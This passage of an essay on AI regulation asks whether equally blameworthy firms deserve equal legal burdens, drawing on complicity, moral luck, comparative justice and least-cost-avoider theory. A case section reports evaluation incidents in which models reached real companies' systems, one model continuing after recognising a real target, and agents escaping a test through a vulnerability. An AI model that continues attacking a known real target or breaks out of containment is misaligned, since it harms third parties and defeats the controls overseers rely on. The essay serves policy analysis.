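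Many firms in the AI supply chain contribute to what another firm does. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew made almost no difference to the destruction, yet it would be strange to conclude that none of the airmen was accountable for it. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each makes. What they owe can still vary with their role and their relationship to the victims.

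Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), make more of the differences. They separate people who carry out a wrong together from those who merely contribute to somebody else's wrong. For a contributor, blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for its own act (whether it acted freely and knew what it was helping with), how much it contributed, and whether it shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They combine these roughly as follows:

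blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility multiplies the other factors in blame, so a supplier that could not have known what it was helping with deserves none, however essential its product was. A supplier deserves some blame if it wanted the wrong to succeed, even when its help made no difference.

The formula also shows that a small change in one score can overturn a finding of equal blame. Suppose two suppliers contribute to a wrong with a badness of 100, and neither shares the wrongdoer's purpose. One scores 0.9 for responsibility and 0.2 for contribution, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.6, so both get 18. If we raise the 0.6 to 0.7, the second supplier gets 21. These scores are invented, and nobody can measure real ones that precisely.

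On Kutz's theory, a contributor that joins the project is therefore accountable for the whole result, as the main actor is, while on Lepora and Goodin's it is usually accountable for less, in proportion to its part. Lepora and Goodin add that contributing to a wrong can be the best choice. After the Rwandan genocide, aid workers in the refugee camps fed killers along with innocent people, but leaving would have meant abandoning the innocent. An evaluator that helps a reckless developer bring a model to market might have a similar defence if its tests also prevent something worse.

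### Two careless firms, one of them unlucky

Suppose two developers, A and B, skip the same security check. Thieves steal A's model and use it to attack a hospital, but nobody tries to steal B's. Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of case in his essay *Moral Luck* (1979). In his example, a lorry driver who has neglected his brakes runs over a child. He will blame himself far more than if the road had been empty, though he would have been just as negligent. Nagel thought we believe both that people are to blame only for what they control and that results matter. He thought neither belief was easy to give up.

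On Michael Zimmerman's view in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), A is to blame for more things than B, including the theft, but not to a greater degree. Michael Moore disagrees, arguing in *Placing Blame* that a wrongdoer who causes harm deserves more punishment than one who merely risks it. After the theft, the covered firm could still claim that the two firms are equally to blame if Zimmerman is right, but not if Moore is. Zimmerman's view is a better guide to preventive duties, because legislators have to impose them before anyone knows which careless firm will be unlucky.

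### A leading developer and a later one

Suppose a large developer trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and a smaller one reaches the same capability a year later. The leader did more to create the danger, and its success may have shown the follower that such a model was possible. If criminals can already use the leader's model, the follower's release adds less risk. But the follower has had a year to learn from other people's accidents, so it has less excuse for failing to foresee harm. It can also copy precautions that the leader had to invent, though they may take up a larger share of its budget.

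Both firms control whether to release their models, but one may have less control afterwards. A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can withdraw the model, while one that publishes them can't recall the copies. The second developer is no less blameworthy for this, because it chose to give up control. Yet the White House told AI companies in August that its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover models with public parameters (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

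The premise can hold for this pair, because the two developers make the same kind of decision about the same kind of product. It is most plausible when both have seen similar test results, can afford similar precautions, and go ahead without them. The leader would have a much weaker case if it claimed only that the smaller firm would have behaved just as badly with enough chips. Nagel calls this kind of difference luck in one's circumstances, and gives the example of a concentration camp officer who might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. The smaller firm may have no better character than the leader, but it is not to blame for the risk from a dangerous model it has not built.

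### A developer and its chip or cloud supplier

Chip companies make an essential contribution, but they usually know much less than the developer. They may have heard that AI in general may be dangerous without knowing that a particular customer's safeguards don't work. A chip company also loses most of its control once it delivers the chips. A cloud company keeps more control because it can see how much computing power a customer is using and can suspend the account, but computing power use doesn't show whether the resulting model is safe.

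On Kutz's theory, a firm that sells a standard product to anyone who wants it does not take part in each customer's project. A cloud company comes closer to taking part if it designs a data centre around one developer's next model and takes a share of the profits. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, most suppliers would score high on contribution but low on responsibility, so they would bear less blame than the developer.

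The developer and the cloud company are therefore usually not equally to blame, though a specific warning could change that. Suppose an engineer at the developer shows the cloud company test results proving that the model can help make a biological weapon, and says that her employer will release it next week. Suspending the account would take minutes, so the cloud company becomes seriously blameworthy if it does nothing. Even then, the developer knew first and decided to release the model. The cloud company could be more to blame than the developer if its own careless security let someone steal the model, but it would then be to blame for that carelessness, not for helping the developer do wrong.

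### A developer and its outside evaluator

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack, usually before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during its tests, which were meant to involve only fictional companies. The models had internet access that they should not have had. OpenAI also disclosed problems in Irregular's tests. These were separate from the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test by exploiting an unknown vulnerability.

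The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from 30 July 2026. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It attributed the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and said its own instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Neither company had noticed. Anthropic said both could have done more to catch the problem by checking the connections beforehand, watching the tests as they ran and reading the records more thoroughly. It also criticised its models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to fixing everything without clearing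 Irregular of blame.

Meta blamed the evaluator more directly. According to Pardesi and Dey, it said on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, saying that her team had worked with its testing partner "on the changes they've now made to their testing processes". Her statement attributed the fixes to Irregular, the testing partner, without openly blaming it. Google had told the three companies but not the public. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini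 hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google's reason for not telling the public was that its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

Irregular admitted mistakes of its own in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which says that "human oversight" led its engineers to give a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, and that internet access was available unintentionally. It also says that clients' tests typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended and the fix was "actually very straightforward".

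Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular's wording made several compromises sound like one.

#### Who was more to blame

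The theories of Kutz and of Lepora and Goodin are of limited use here, because Irregular was not helping a developer carry out a wrong. Both firms seem to have been careless, so Thompson's approach of judging each separately is better.

Irregular had more control over the test network. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that developers rely on infrastructure that is often outside their control. But the developers had trained the models, and Anthropic had written the mistaken instructions and run its models without the monitoring and filters it uses for the public versions. The confusion may also have been mutual, since a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically used the internet.

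Lahav said the fix was easy, which counts against everyone who should have checked, because skipping an easy precaution is harder to excuse. But the problem was probably harder to notice than to fix. As Irregular observes, records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when the test is going to plan. Luck also mattered, because the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so the same carelessness about internet access usually hurt nobody.

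The companies also behaved differently afterwards. Anthropic searched its own records for incidents and published what it found within a week. Google said nothing publicly until the press had the story. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Yet *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to a later statement from Irregular, the firm had told all four developers by the end of July. Irregular said it was respecting its customers' disclosure processes, which is a reasonable motive for a contractor but left the public with an incomplete picture. These differences affect how much criticism each company deserves overall, but not who was to blame for the open connection.

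Irregular looks more at fault for the network, and Anthropic for the behaviour of a model that continued after recognising a real target, so neither firm seems clearly more to blame. That is the weakest of the three senses of "equally blameworthy", and it is not enough to support the covered firm's argument. Meta and Google have published too little about their own precautions to support even that conclusion about them.

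#### Whether the new auditor laws would reach Irregular

California and Illinois have both passed laws about AI auditors since the spring, but neither seems to cover tests like these. California's law defines an AI auditor as anyone who assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party, which is broad enough to include Irregular (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). But its main duties concern a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can hack measures the model's abilities, so it probably isn't a covered audit, although a future state law requiring such tests could make this less clear.

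From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California will have to register with the state. Registered auditors must be independent of the company they audit and may not review their own work. They must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, report the limits of what they examined and keep their records for ten years. The state can strike auditors who break the rules off the register and refer them to the Attorney General. These duties would help against an auditor that approved a bad safety programme to please a client. None of them specifically covers keeping a dangerous model away from the internet, though recognised standards might eventually do so.

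Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in early July, mainly regulates developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, starting in 2028. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its safety framework and may have no financial interest in the developer. That restriction limits whom a developer can hire, but it doesn't regulate how an evaluator runs a hacking test.

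The Illinois law also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new frontier model. Under the version that the Senate passed, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. Handing a model to Irregular would therefore not require a report, even though the 2026 incidents happened at that stage.

Anthropic could therefore correctly say that the Illinois law will bind it and that neither state's law is likely to cover Irregular's tests, but that doesn't show that the two companies are equally to blame. Chip and cloud suppliers are usually less to blame than the developers they serve. Equal blame is most plausible between competing developers. Even then, to establish it, the covered firm would need to know its rival's test results and which precautions the rival had rejected, and an exempt rival doesn't have to publish either.

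## Treating like cases alike

Suppose a covered firm, A, obtains the test results of its exempt rival, B, and proves that the two are equally to blame. A still has to show that equal blame calls for equal legal burdens, which is the third premise of its argument. The usual support for that premise is the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that justice requires treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently in proportion to their differences. Hardly anyone rejects this principle, but it may have too little content to help A.

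### Whether equality is an empty idea

Peter Westen, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. "Alike" has to mean alike in the respect that matters. Otherwise the principle would either apply to nobody, because no two people are alike in every respect, or require the same treatment for everybody, because any two are alike in some respect. We need a further rule to settle which respect matters, and once we have that rule, we can simply apply it. The principle then adds only that people whom a rule requires us to treat alike "should by the rule be treated alike", which is circular.

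Suppose A has more than $500 million in revenue and B doesn't. Assigning audits by blame would mean auditing both firms, while assigning them by revenue would mean auditing only A. Each rule treats like cases alike by its own measure, so A needs an argument other than the principle of equality to show that blame is the right measure for audits. Westen also thought that talk of equality distorts people's decisions because they forget that it depends on another rule. This mistake may explain some of the third premise's appeal, since it is easy to slide from "equally blameworthy" to "equal".

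Westen's critics replied that rules have the same flaw. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, published the same year, considers the US constitutional rule against laws abridging the freedom of speech, and a protester who hangs the governor in effigy. The word "speech" doesn't settle whether the rule protects him. A court has to ask whether his act is more like a public speech against the governor or more like a real hanging. Judges therefore need comparisons to apply rules, and if comparison is empty, rules are too. The same difficulty arises over whether a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model has "trained" one, though a numerical threshold leaves less room for such arguments. But Burton's reply shows only that lawyers can't do without comparison, so A still needs a reason to compare firms by blame.

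In *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* (2016), legal scholar Kenneth Simons gives a more direct reason to think that equality has content. He imagines a judge who may choose any sentence between five and ten years. She gives one offender five years and his accomplice ten, though they played identical parts in the crime. Both sentences are lawful, and neither offender had a right to a particular number of years. Yet the judge has treated the accomplice unjustly, and we can't explain how without mentioning the other offender. Westen could reply that she broke a rule requiring equal sentences for equal participation, but that is itself a rule of equality.

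Peters (2000), in an exchange with Simons, remained sceptical of what he calls "prescriptive equality", roughly the idea that treating one person in a certain way is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. The idea is odd when the first decision was a mistake. If a teacher misreads one pupil's wrong answer and gives it full marks, it isn't obvious that she now has a reason to give other pupils full marks for the same answer. Similarly, if legislators were wrong to exempt B, it isn't obvious that they now have a reason to exempt A.

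### Comparative and noncomparative justice

The unequal sentences illustrate a distinction that Joel Feinberg drew in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). In comparative justice, what a person is due depends on how other people fare, as when a family divides a cake, whereas in noncomparative justice it doesn't. Imprisoning an innocent woman is unjust to her, and it would be no less unjust to her if the court imprisoned every other innocent person too.

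One way to tell whether a complaint is comparative is to imagine that the other people don't exist. A's complaint about B would disappear, so it is comparative, while the innocent prisoner's complaint would remain. Simons adds that we can usually correct a comparative injustice by changing how either party is treated, or both. The judge could give both offenders five years, ten years or seven. Similarly, auditing B would answer A's complaint as fully as not auditing A.

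A safety duty can be unjust in itself or in comparison with what other firms bear. A duty to send the government a thousand pages every morning would be unreasonable even if every developer had it. But within reasonable limits, desert doesn't set an exact burden, such as one audit a year. How much A should bear depends partly on how the legislature shares out the work, and Feinberg counted the distribution of burdens among the occasions for comparative justice. Hurka (2014) argues that economic desert is more holistic than the desert involved in punishment, meaning that it depends more on the whole pattern of who gets what. If a safety duty is more like a tax than a prison sentence, comparisons should matter more to it than to punishment.

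Comparative justice allows firm A to ask why it bears more than firm B, but the answer need not depend on blame. When a government shares out a burden, blame is often the wrong measure. For example, a city that needs a flood wall builds it on the land beside the river, regardless of who neglected the drains.

Blame is a more natural measure in criminal law, and Feinberg relied on it there more than most people would. According to Ken O'Day, Feinberg proposed that the definitions of crimes should not depend on whether the act caused harm. Someone who shot at a man and missed would face the same punishment as someone who shot and killed him. Feinberg argued that the two are equally blameworthy, so punishing them differently is arbitrary. His argument supports the third premise when the burden is a punishment. But even then, philosophers disagree about whether punishing one guilty person wrongs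 him if another goes unpunished.

### Executing some of the guilty

The best-known version of this disagreement concerns the death penalty. Van den Haag (1986), in *The Ultimate Punishment*, wrote that the United States had about 20,000 homicides in an average year, fewer than 300 death sentences and, in recent years, no more than thirty executions. Opponents complained that race, money or chance determined which murderers died. Ernest van den Haag, who taught jurisprudence at Fordham University, replied that this would not make the execution of any guilty person unjust, even if it were true. His argument was roughly this:

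1. A punishment is just to a person who deserves it.
2. Whether he deserves it depends on his own guilt.
3. Another person's escape doesn't change his guilt.
4. So another person's escape doesn't make his punishment unjust.

Van den Haag accepted that, on this view, a lottery among the guilty would do no injustice to those it selected for execution. The injustice would be letting the others off. He thought "unequal justice" was still better than letting guilty people escape for the sake of equality.

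The claims about guilt are hard to dispute, because a murderer is no less guilty when another murderer has a better lawyer. The claim that only desert matters to whether a punishment is just is weaker. Dolinko (1986), in *How to Criticize the Death Penalty*, objected that it leaves out the comparative side of justice. He imagined three societies. One imprisons all its murderers, another executes black murderers and imprisons white ones, and the third decides by rolling dice. If murderers deserve death, van den Haag has to rank the first society lowest, because it gives none of them what they deserve. Dolinko found such a theory "hard to take seriously". He also pointed out that mercy sometimes permits less punishment than a person deserves, but we have no matching concept that permits more. A society that spares all its murderers may therefore do no injustice.

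Stephen Nathanson (1985), in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?*, took the other side from van den Haag. Stichter (2014), in *The Structure of Death Penalty Arguments*, describes his example of a teacher who catches three students plagiarising and punishes only one. The student deserves the penalty, but Nathanson thinks that the teacher has still treated him unjustly. If for some reason she can't punish all three, she should punish none of them. Applied to executions, the argument goes like this:

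1. The state executes some murderers and spares others who are equally guilty.
2. Nothing relevant to their crimes explains the choice.
3. Choosing in this way wrongs the people it executes, even if they deserve to die.
4. The state can't stop choosing in this way as long as it executes anyone.
5. So it should execute nobody.

Dolinko cites studies in which a small number of factors predicted death sentences fairly well, which suggests that the sentences were less arbitrary than they looked. Nathanson also had a separate worry that courts can't reliably identify the people who deserve to die. That complaint is noncomparative, because it would apply even if the state executed every murderer it convicted.

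The third step is convincing in the classroom, but this may be because we assume the teacher had a bad reason, such as liking the other two students. If a fire had instead destroyed their essays, so that she could prove only one case, the outcome would be just as unequal, but the punished student would have much less to complain about. The reason for the inequality therefore seems to be what wrongs him in the original case.

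The conclusion that the state should execute nobody is harder to defend. Stichter points out that abolishing the death penalty would leave the arbitrariness in place, because courts would go on sentencing some murderers to life without parole and others to less for the same bad reasons. A consistent reformer might have to keep reducing punishments until there were none left. Dolinko likewise argued that a process as capricious as the critics described couldn't justify any serious punishment. Nathanson answered that death is a special case because it is far more severe than any other punishment and, unlike some other punishments, appears unnecessary for public safety.

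### When the burden is an audit

Neither argument fits A very well. Van den Haag could tell a condemned man that he was getting what he deserved. A legislature can't say the same to A, because an audit isn't something that firms deserve. It needs another reason, such as the danger of A's models. But Nathanson's reasons for singling out the death penalty don't help A either. An audit is mild by comparison, and its whole purpose is public safety. The state can also refund the cost of a mistaken audit, whereas it can't compensate someone it has executed.

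The method of selection also differs. Critics of the death penalty objected to a series of decisions by prosecutors, juries and governors, often made with no clear standard, whereas SB 53 has a revenue threshold that any firm can look up. This gives firms warning and makes it harder for an official to favour a friend, but it doesn't make the threshold sensible. Suppose a teacher announces on the first day of term that she will fail only plagiarists whose surnames begin with A to M. A cheat called Adams has been warned, but he can still complain about the rule. Now suppose she announces instead that she will run plagiarism software only on final dissertations, because they count for most of the degree. If the software catches Adams, he has little ground for complaint, even though many first-year cheats escape. The part of Nathanson's argument that still applies is that there must be a relevant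 reason for the selection.

Simons was criticising Deborah Hellman's theory of discrimination, and the two disagree about what is wrong when there is no such reason. One of her examples is a university that stupidly prefers applicants who wear glasses. On her view, as Simons describes it, the policy restricts the other applicants' liberty without a good reason, which is a noncomparative wrong, and people with good eyesight merely have the bad luck to be the ones affected. Simons replies that the university could easily foresee and avoid this effect, so the unequal treatment is a wrong in itself. Hellman answered in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that his critique rested on a confusion, and maintained that discrimination can be either a comparative or an independent wrong.

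Their disagreement matters to A because a legislature can have a good reason to audit A but no good reason to exempt B. Suppose A's models are dangerous enough to justify an audit, but legislators tossed a coin and exempted B, whose models are equally dangerous. A can't complain that the law burdens it for no reason, so any grievance it has must be the comparative kind that Simons defends. A does seem to have that grievance if the state could easily have audited both firms. If the state could audit only one, a coin toss might be a fair way to choose.

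### Two inspection teams for five firms

Suppose five developers are equally to blame for neglecting safety. Without supervision, each has a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and full-time supervision would reduce this to 1 per cent. The regulator has two teams, each able to supervise only one firm at a time, and training three more will take several years. Until then, it can treat all five firms equally at any one time only by supervising none of them.

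| Arrangement | Accidents expected in a century | Equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise no firm | 20 | Yes, at once |
| Supervise the same two firms throughout | 14 | No |
| Supervise two at a time, moving every two years | 16 | Only over time |
| Supervise all five | 5 | Yes, but not yet possible |

Supervising nobody would achieve equality immediately, but it would lead to six extra accidents a century. If the average accident does $1 billion of damage, that is an average of $60 million a year. If supervision costs each supervised firm $5 million a year, ending it would save the two firms $10 million a year between them and leave everyone else much worse off.

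Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit, who named the levelling-down objection to equality, was thinking of cases in which making people equal harms some and benefits nobody. Here, levelling down does benefit the two supervised firms, but most of the harm falls on the public, who are not among the parties seeking equal treatment. That makes it worse than the classroom case, since a teacher who lets off three plagiarists doesn't endanger anyone. It is hard to see how a claim to equal treatment between developers could justify exposing other people to six more accidents.

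The regulator could rotate the teams among the firms, so the numbers don't show that it may supervise the same two permanently. The table assumes that a team needs a year to get to know a firm, and that the risk falls only to 3 per cent during that year. If the team then stays for a second year at 1 per cent, the average risk for a supervised firm is 2 per cent, and the total is 16 accidents a century. Rotation would treat the firms equally over a decade, but it would lead to two more accidents a century than permanent selection. A regulator could reasonably reject it for that reason. But if the teams were fully effective from the first day, rotation would cause no extra accidents, and the two firms could fairly ask why the regulator never rotated its teams.

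The regulator might also divide each team's time. If a part-time team reduced risk in proportion to its hours, giving every firm two-fifths of a team would reduce each firm's risk to 2.8 per cent. The five firms would again have 14 accidents a century between them, but with no inequality. The case for lasting selection therefore depends on supervision being hard to move and hard to divide. That may be true of the close technical scrutiny that the FRONTIER Act would require of very large developers. But a duty to publish a safety framework uses no inspectors, so a legislature that exempts B from publication needs some other reason, such as the cost to a small firm.

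A shortage of inspectors also affects what A can ask for. We can usually correct a comparative injustice by treating the worse-off party better or the better-off party worse, but Simons notes that the law sometimes permits only one of these remedies. An employer that violates the Equal Pay Act has to raise the lower wage and can't cut the higher one. A legislature could likewise accept that B's exemption is unfair to A, but correct it only by extending the duty to B. A's complaint, even if it is sound, would then be a reason to hire more inspectors so that the duty can cover B.

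### General laws and lists of firms

A could also appeal to the rule of law. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek argued that laws should be general rules, made without knowing which particular people they will affect. He thought that someone who obeys such a rule is not submitting to anyone else's will. But he accepted that a law may apply only to people with a certain trait, and he suggested a test for when this is acceptable. If most people inside the group and most people outside it approve of the distinction, it probably serves both. If only the insiders approve, it is a privilege, and if only the outsiders approve, it is discrimination.

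The test is hard to apply to a handful of AI developers. At least one covered firm, Anthropic, has recommended sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. But a covered firm may support the distinction out of self-interest, perhaps because regulation reassures its customers, and an exempt firm has an obvious reason to like its exemption. In a group of five, one company changing its mind can also reverse the majority. Approval on both sides is therefore weak evidence that the distinction is fair.

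Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, required less. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is to have no rules and decide every dispute separately. Fuller's demand for generality is that there must be rules. He regarded the further demand that laws should not name particular people as a principle of fairness, not a condition for having law at all. SB 53 easily meets Fuller's demand. A statute that imposed clear standing duties on three named companies might meet it too, in which case A would have to argue that the statute was unfair.

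There is a good argument that a law naming the firms it covers is less fair than one using a compute threshold. A threshold covers an exempt firm once it trains a big enough model, and a new developer can avoid the duties by keeping its models smaller. A listed company can't avoid the duties by changing what it builds, while a newcomer with a more dangerous model has no duties until the legislature acts again. A list is also easier to abuse, because legislators know exactly whom they are hurting and unlisted firms have little reason to care how harsh the duties are. Under a threshold, any developer that hopes to grow has a reason to object to excessive duties, because it may have to bear them later.

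Legislators can target particular firms without naming them by describing a class that only those firms fit. A German tariff of 1902 set a special rate of duty for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month each summer at 800 metres or higher. This allowed Germany to favour Swiss cattle without mentioning Switzerland. A modern legislature could do something similar by regulating every company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before 1 January 2026, since no company could later join or leave that class. A threshold that firms can still cross can also look suspicious if it falls just below one firm's revenue and just above its rival's, though this proves little by itself, because any threshold falls between some pair of firms.

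Naming a company is not always objectionable. Court judgments name the parties, and a fair court applies the same rule to them as to anyone else. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the EU threshold is similar, because each decision concerns one provider but has to rest on criteria that apply to all providers. A provider has more reason to worry if nobody can say which criterion it met.

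### When selection wrongs the covered firm

A's third premise is too strong, because legislators can have good reasons to burden only one of two equally blameworthy firms. A more defensible premise is that legislators owe A a relevant reason for the difference in treatment. They can fail to give one in at least four ways.

Legislators might single out firms on an irrelevant ground. A law that audited only developers with offices near the sea would wrong the coastal firms, even if it was clearly written and those firms needed auditing. But legislators may use a rough measure if it is related to the purpose of the law and a better one would be too costly or too easy to manipulate. Simons observes that people who object to racial preferences don't usually object to a minimum driving age, although it excludes some capable young drivers and admits some terrible older ones.

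Officials may also act from hostility. Suppose a governor asks for a threshold that will catch A because its chief executive has criticised him. A has a grievance even if the threshold is reasonable, and would have one even if B didn't exist, because the governor is using public power to punish a critic. Mixed motives are harder to judge. If some legislators wanted revenge and others wanted safety, A can condemn the first group but may still have to accept the audit.

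Favouritism towards B is a more purely comparative wrong. If legislators exempt B because its investors paid for their campaigns, A may have no objection to its own audit in itself, and the audit may well protect people. But A now has to compete with a firm that has bought an exemption from the same cost. Extending the audit requirement to B would correct this unfairness without making anyone less safe.

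Finally, legislators may have no plan to revisit an exemption that was reasonable when they made it. For the first few years, the regulator with two inspection teams can point to its shortage of staff. If it never tries to train the other three teams, or trains them and still leaves three firms unsupervised, the shortage no longer explains the difference. SB 53's yearly review of its definitions partly guards against this. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds. If B turned out to be as dangerous as A, they could treat the two firms equally only by exempting A as well, unless Congress passed a new Act.

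## Ability to prevent harm as a ground for legal duty

Legislators who impose a duty on one firm and exempt an equally blameworthy rival owe the first firm a relevant reason. The main alternative to blame is that the firm is best able to prevent the harm. People often reason this way outside the law. When a pipe bursts in a block of flats, the neighbours ask who has the key to the stopcock before they ask who neglected the pipe.

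### The least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, worked out the economic version of this idea in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. According to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, before he and the economist Ronald Coase wrote about the subject, people thought the only relevant economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. Some accidents are therefore not worth preventing, because spending $50 to avoid an expected loss of $10 leaves society $40 worse off.

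The least-cost avoider is the party that can most cheaply reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Calabresi identified this party by imagining that the law made an arbitrary person pay for every accident of a certain kind. That person would want to bribe someone to be more careful, and the least-cost avoider is whoever would be most worth bribing. One party takes the precaution and another pays for it, so the best party to prevent a harm need not be the one that should bear the cost.

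Courts rarely know what everyone's precautions would cost. American judges often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If there is a 1 per cent chance of losing $5,000, the expected loss is $50, so failing to take a $30 precaution is negligent. To apply the formula, a court needs to know the probability of the accident, the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution.

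In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that courts ask the easier question of which party is in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party would then pay for the accidents and decide for itself which precautions were worthwhile.

They applied the test to a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A clear warning doesn't help much, because a user can't tell whether she is the one in a million. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or a way to identify the people at risk. If the product were a cosmetic with many substitutes and came with a reliable test for susceptibility, the user might become the better judge. But if it were a medicine and her only hope of survival, she would have no real choice even if she knew her risk, so the manufacturer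 should still pay.

A hospital that buys access to an AI model is often in the user's position. The developer may warn it that the model occasionally gives dangerous advice, but the hospital can't retrain the model and may not be able to tell when the advice is bad. But if the hospital connects the model to its drug pumps without telling anyone, it is more like the person in another of their examples who drives a lawnmower along the pavement. That person is better placed than the manufacturer to judge whether doing so is worth the risk.

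### One developer or 500 deployers

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million to reduce the expected loss from its model by $10 million. The 500 businesses that deploy the model could achieve the same reduction, but they would have to spend $50,000 each, or $25 million in total. Society would gain $8 million if the developer took the precaution and lose $15 million if the deployers did, so the developer should have the duty, though different figures could change the answer.

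| Change to the example | Developer's cost | Deployers' total cost | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $25 million | The developer |
| A cheap filter reduces each deployer's cost to $3,000 | $2 million | $1.5 million | All 500 deployers |
| The risk comes entirely from 30 hospitals | $2 million | $1.5 million | The 30 hospitals |
| The developer would have to remove a popular feature | $12 million | $25 million | Nobody |

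With 500 deployers, the duty moves to them when the cost to each falls below $4,000. If the risk comes from only 30 of them, all hospitals, a law that bound only those hospitals would be selective, but it would exempt the other 470 deployers because they had no harm to prevent. In the last row, either precaution would cost more than it saved, though the developer might still have to compensate the victims.

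Legislators can also impose duties on more than one party. If the developer's $2 million repair prevented only $6 million of the loss, and $1.5 million of checks at the hospitals prevented another $3 million, both precautions would be worth taking.

Lawsuits alone may not produce the right precautions. The legal scholar Ehud Guttel points out that when many parties could each prevent a harm, a court may divide the liability so that each party's share is less than the cost of care. Suppose any one of the 500 deployers could prevent the whole $10 million loss by spending $50,000 to investigate the flaw and report it. If all 500 expect to divide the damages equally, each would pay only $20,000. Each therefore has a financial reason to do nothing, although together they would lose 200 times what the investigation costs.

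Uncertainty about who is the cheapest avoider causes a similar problem. *Least Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa 2004) shows that parties who can't observe each other's costs can't predict which of them a court will hold liable. Each party's precautions also reduce the chance of liability for both, so each relies too much on the other. The subtitle of the article's later version describes this as a "tragedy of common safety". The article finds that regulation removes the problem, which is a reason for a statute to announce in advance who has to act.

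These arguments explain why a law might bind developers and exempt deployers, but not why it would bind developer A and exempt developer B. A can repair its own model but not B's. Each firm is the least-cost avoider of the harm from its own model, so the principle seems to require a duty for both.

An exemption for B needs a further reason, such as the duty costing more at B than the harm it prevents there. The duty might cost any developer $2 million, because most of the work is the same regardless of the model, but prevent $10 million of expected loss at A and only $1 million at B. Binding B would then waste $1 million. Whether a firm's size is a good sign of such a difference is an empirical question. If the duty is worth its cost at B but B can't afford it, a subsidy may be better than an exemption. Calabresi and Hirschoff considered a similar problem with medicines, where liability might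 leave too few manufacturers in business, and thought a government subsidy would be far better than denying liability.

A could still be the best firm to do some work for the whole industry. For example, a test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may only need to be designed once, and A may have the biologists to do it. B would still have to run the test on its own model or allow someone else to run it.

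### Gatekeepers

The party that can prevent a harm is sometimes a supplier or adviser. A gatekeeper can stop somebody else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, as an accountant can refuse to sign a fraudulent company's accounts. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such people liable for misconduct that they did not commit and were not the main ones to profit from. He set four conditions:

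1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
2. Gatekeepers don't have enough private incentive to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

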